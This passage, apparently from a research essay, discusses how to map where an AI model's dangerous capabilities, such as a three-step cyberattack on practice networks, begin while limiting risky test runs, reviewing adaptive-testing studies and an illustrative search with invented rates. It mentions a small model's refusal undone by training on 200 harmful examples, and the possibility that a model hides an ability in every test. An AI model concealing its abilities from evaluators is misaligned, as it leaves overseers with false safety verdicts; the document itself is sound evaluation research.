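The structure of a task can provide better evidence. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes RangeBench, a set of 1,148 practice networks in which an attacker has to take over three machines in order. Each machine is out of reach until the attacker controls the one before it, so the success rate for the whole attack cannot exceed the success rate for the first machine. An evaluator can measure this upper limit using runs that stop at the first machine.

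This works only if no other route leads to the later machines, and it provides little information about a model that is already good at the first step. If the first step succeeds 90% of the time, the evaluator has to rely on an earlier model with a wide margin, or accept that the first test may be a crossing.

### Results that understate ability

Any evaluation can underestimate a model if it elicits the model's abilities poorly, and the gap between what a model shows and what it can do may be easy to close. In one example from *DANGERLENS* (2026), a small Qwen model refused a request, but the researchers could read the word "phishing" from its internal state. After they trained the model on 200 harmful examples, it answered the same request unsafely and used that word. This shows that a refusal is weak evidence of ignorance. It doesn't show that the model could run a phishing campaign, which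 takes far more than having the concept.

An adaptive search makes such errors more harmful because each result also affects the predictions for other conditions. For example, the earlier model with a command line succeeds 36% of the time at four hours and 58% at sixteen. If a faulty tool lowered the four-hour result to 15% and was repaired before the next test, an evaluator who assumed a rise of at most 28 percentage points would expect no more than 43% at sixteen hours. The safe rule would then allow the sixteen-hour test, which would be a crossing because the model's actual success rate there is 58%.

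One fix is to treat elicitation as another condition to vary. The evaluator repeats some tests with better prompts, tools and further training, and calls a condition safe only once extra effort has stopped raising the success rate. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) suggests reporting the gap between an inner bound on what the model can do, based on what tests have brought out, and an outer bound on what it might still be able to do. A wide gap would mean that there is little evidence for a "safe" verdict. But no rule for choosing tests will reveal an ability that the model hides in every test.

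### Each new model brings a new function

A developer can keep the function fixed by freezing a copy of the model and wiping the test environment between runs. Outsiders who test a model through an online service have less control, because the company may update the model during the search.

A harder problem is that a map of where one model is dangerous is out of date when the next model arrives. Evaluators can save tests by using earlier models' results to predict the new one's. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, does this with a Gaussian process built from earlier models' results on the same questions. On several benchmarks, competing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many tests as ProEval to estimate a model's average score to within one percentage point. But when the predictions came from models that behaved differently from the new one, the error was up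 to 100 times larger. ProEval therefore makes no estimate if fewer than three earlier models resemble the new one.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, found a similar weakness. They placed models and prompts on a single scale, calibrated with nine reference models. Models higher on the scale for harmful requests refuse more reliably. For new models within the range of the reference models, a quick adaptive test differed from the full test by an average of 0.13 units. For the three models outside that range, the average error was 0.74 units, and the quick test always made the model look safer. With the largest error, 1.31 units, the quick test would predict a 79% refusal rate on a prompt for which the full test predicts 50%.

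Evaluators worry most about a model that is more capable than any before it, and earlier models are least helpful in that case. When the range was too narrow, Wang and colleagues generated new prompts suited to the new model and added them to the scale, which requires extra tests.

Another fix is to use old results to choose which tests to run, but not to judge whether a condition is safe. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, designed error bars that are valid in theory even if the predictions from earlier models are wrong. In their simulations, the error bars shrank more slowly when the new model differed from the old ones. With this approach, bad predictions waste tests but do not cause a dangerous condition to be judged safe.

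### The price of a crossing

There seem to be no published estimates of how much harm a crossing causes in an AI evaluation, and with good containment the harm may be close to zero.

The egg puzzle gives a rough idea of how many extra tests it takes to allow fewer crossings. With 100 levels, lowering the limit from five crossings to two adds seven tests in the worst case, which is worthwhile if avoiding one crossing justifies more than about 2.3 extra tests. Lowering it from two to one adds 86, which is worthwhile only if avoiding that crossing justifies more than 86 extra tests.

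Suppose a test costs $500 and an incident costs $1 million:

| Chance of an incident per crossing | Expected cost of a crossing | Worth going from five crossings to two? | Worth going from two to one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 23,500 | $43 | No | No |
| 1 in 500 | $2,000 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 12 | $83,000 | Yes | Yes |

The top and bottom rates come from treating every run in the Anthropic and AISI reviews as a crossing. They are not forecasts, and $1 million is too much for the AISI cases, in which nobody found any resulting harm. But the answer clearly depends more on containment than on the search method. An evaluator could estimate the incident rate from logs of earlier runs and set the crossing budget accordingly. Where a single incident could be catastrophic, even a very low rate may justify a strict limit.

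### What adaptive testing has saved

Several studies have shown that choosing tests adaptively can reduce the number of tests needed to evaluate language models. Kher and colleagues estimate how many prompts in a benchmark have a success rate above a chosen threshold. After each answer, their method updates the estimate for that prompt, then picks the prompt whose next answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the total. This is a form of level set estimation in which a result on one prompt doesn't affect the estimate for any other.

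On two agent benchmarks, one with simulated household tasks and one with web research, the method needed 43–44% fewer attempts than giving every prompt the same number. On MT-Bench, which compared two models' answers, it needed over 50% fewer. The agent benchmarks were small, with 15 tasks and 27 questions.

On the 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, the method saved almost nothing at a threshold of 95%, because most refusal rates were above 95% and confirming such high rates takes many answers. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the method saved 54–84%. But an 80% threshold counts a request as reliably refused even if it gets a harmful answer one time in six, so the wish to reduce testing is not a good reason for a developer to loosen a safety threshold.

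*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from school exams. The method estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates safer models from less safe ones, then gives each model the questions that should reveal most about it. The table shows how closely the resulting ranking of models matched the full benchmark's ranking (1 is a perfect match).

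| Benchmark | All questions | Questions used | Match, adaptive choice | Match, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Ranking models with six questions instead of 5,694 reduces testing, but the ranking doesn't show whether any of the models is safe enough. If a model answers six randomly chosen questions safely, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Choosing questions at random also worked as well as choosing them adaptively on HarmBench, and better on SafetyBench.

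Hsu and Shekhar likewise found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes beat their more elaborate rules, and that no rule was best on all of their synthetic test sets. Adaptive rules can do worse than random choice because they rely on imperfect predictions and because they concentrate on a few questions. An evaluator should therefore compare any adaptive rule with random choice before trusting it.

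Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a smaller model to choose the examples for testing a larger one. On text classification, such as judging whether a film review is positive, this reduced the error in the estimated performance by 32% on average compared with random choice. The method did badly in one case, which they traced to wrong labels in the dataset. A method that looks for surprising results will probably find many mislabelled examples, so a dangerous capability evaluation would need a reliable way to score each attempt.

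In *Active Testing of Binary Classification Model Using Level Set Estimation*, Ochiai, Seno and colleagues applied level set estimation itself to model testing and needed fewer labelled examples than existing methods. The models they tested sorted items into two classes, and none of the tests was dangerous.

### No study has limited the crossings

No published study appears to have mapped where a dangerous capability begins in a language model while limiting how many tests cross that boundary. The reductions described above are in the total number of tests, and some of the methods would increase the number that cross the boundary.

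ProEval comes closest, because it uses a Gaussian process to find the region where a model's failure score is at or above a threshold. This has the same mathematical form as a dangerous region. But its rule for choosing tests is almost the reverse of safe exploration. It considers only inputs where

μ(*x*) + βσ(*x*) ≥ *h*,

and picks the most uncertain of them. Safe exploration allows only tests where the left-hand side is *below* *h*. With β = 1.96 and a threshold of 0.5, ProEval's rule would exclude candidate A, consider B and C, and test C, which has a 69% chance of being dangerous.

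Huang and colleagues' rule finds failures efficiently, as intended. On StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge reasoning questions, 46–48% of the tests it chose found a failure, compared with 17% of randomly chosen tests. Wrong answers to these questions harm nobody, but if each failure were a working cyberattack, the rule would produce nearly three times as many attacks as random choice from the same number of tests.

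Wang and colleagues also deliberately search for the boundary. Their search favours prompts that a model handles correctly about half the time, which for harmful requests means prompts it refuses about half the time. Fifty such prompts, tried 40 times each, would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. The search measures whether the model answers, so it doesn't show whether those answers would help anyone do harm.

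None of these studies searches for the time limit or set of tools at which a model becomes dangerous, though some developers may have done such work without publishing it. Until someone publishes a result, the case for limiting crossings depends on success in other fields and on the five assumptions above.

### An illustrative search for a cyber capability

A small search with invented success rates illustrates what could be feasible now. The goal is to find when one frozen model, with one fixed set of tools, completes a three-step attack on a practice network in at least half of its runs.

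The two conditions are the time allowed and the number of machines on the network. RangeBench already has 287 different attacks, each in four networks of about 7, 12, 31 and 50 machines. It allows one hour per run, so an evaluator would have to extend it for longer runs. These are the true success rates, which the evaluator doesn't know:

| Time allowed | 50 machines | 31 machines | 12 machines | 7 machines |
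|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 11% | 20% | **60%** |
| 16 hours | 12% | 22% | **65%** | **81%** |

The search assumes that more time never lowers the success rate and that a larger network never raises it. The evaluator can make the time assumption true by definition, as described earlier. The size assumption is plausible because a larger network gives the model more ways to go wrong, but it needs checking.

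The starting set for the search is fifteen minutes and seven machines. The evaluator first checks whether this condition is safe, using runs that stop at the first machine. If the model rarely reaches the first machine, the whole attack must also be below the threshold.

The evaluator makes up to 40 runs per condition, each with a different attack, and clears the condition if at most 12 succeed. Testing can stop early at 13 successes or 28 failures, because the remaining runs can't change the result. A condition with a true success rate of exactly 50% has only a 0.8% chance of being cleared. If the condition is cleared, the evaluator allows more time on the same network; otherwise, the evaluator keeps the time the same and moves to the next larger network.

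| Step | Condition | Result | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes, 7 machines (first machine only) | Cleared | More time |
| 2 | 1 hour, 7 machines | Cleared | More time |
| 3 | 4 hours, 7 machines | Not cleared | Larger network |
| 4 | 4 hours, 12 machines | Cleared | More time |
| 5 | 16 hours, 12 machines | Not cleared | Larger network |
| 6 | 16 hours, 31 machines | Cleared | Stop |

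Six tested conditions are enough to classify all 16. If the first step succeeds 15% of the time at the start, the search takes about 180 runs on average, of which about 42 are crossings. Testing every condition 40 times would take 640 runs, with 120 crossings. The search has about an 86% chance of producing exactly this map, and nearly all the other outcomes are false alarms.

The evaluator has a budget of 100 crossings. Nobody can directly see which runs are crossings, so every run at a condition the evaluator fails to clear counts against the budget. The evaluator may start a new condition only if at least 40 crossings remain.

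The search ends when the evaluator cannot lengthen the time limit or enlarge the network any further, or when fewer than 40 crossings remain. It also stops immediately if a run touches anything outside the practice network. The evaluator treats a condition as dangerous unless the results have shown, directly or by inference, that it is safe.

Each failure to clear a condition uses up one of the four network sizes, so the search can test at most four dangerous conditions before its first missed danger. If the two assumptions hold, the chance of any missed danger is at most 4 × 0.8%, or about 3%, and the search stays within its crossing budget with the same confidence. The evaluator could check the assumption about size with a few runs at conditions cleared only by inference, such as four hours with 31 machines. These runs are not crossings if the assumption is right.

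The result would apply to this model with these tools and prompts, on attacks like the ones tested. It would not cover better elicitation, real networks with defenders, or the next model. It would also be an average over many attacks, so the model might still succeed almost every time at a few of them.

A cleared condition would also not be safe against an attacker who can keep trying. At sixteen hours with 31 machines, the model succeeds in 22% of runs, so an attacker with three independent attempts has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who wants to account for repeated attempts has to set a lower threshold before the search begins.
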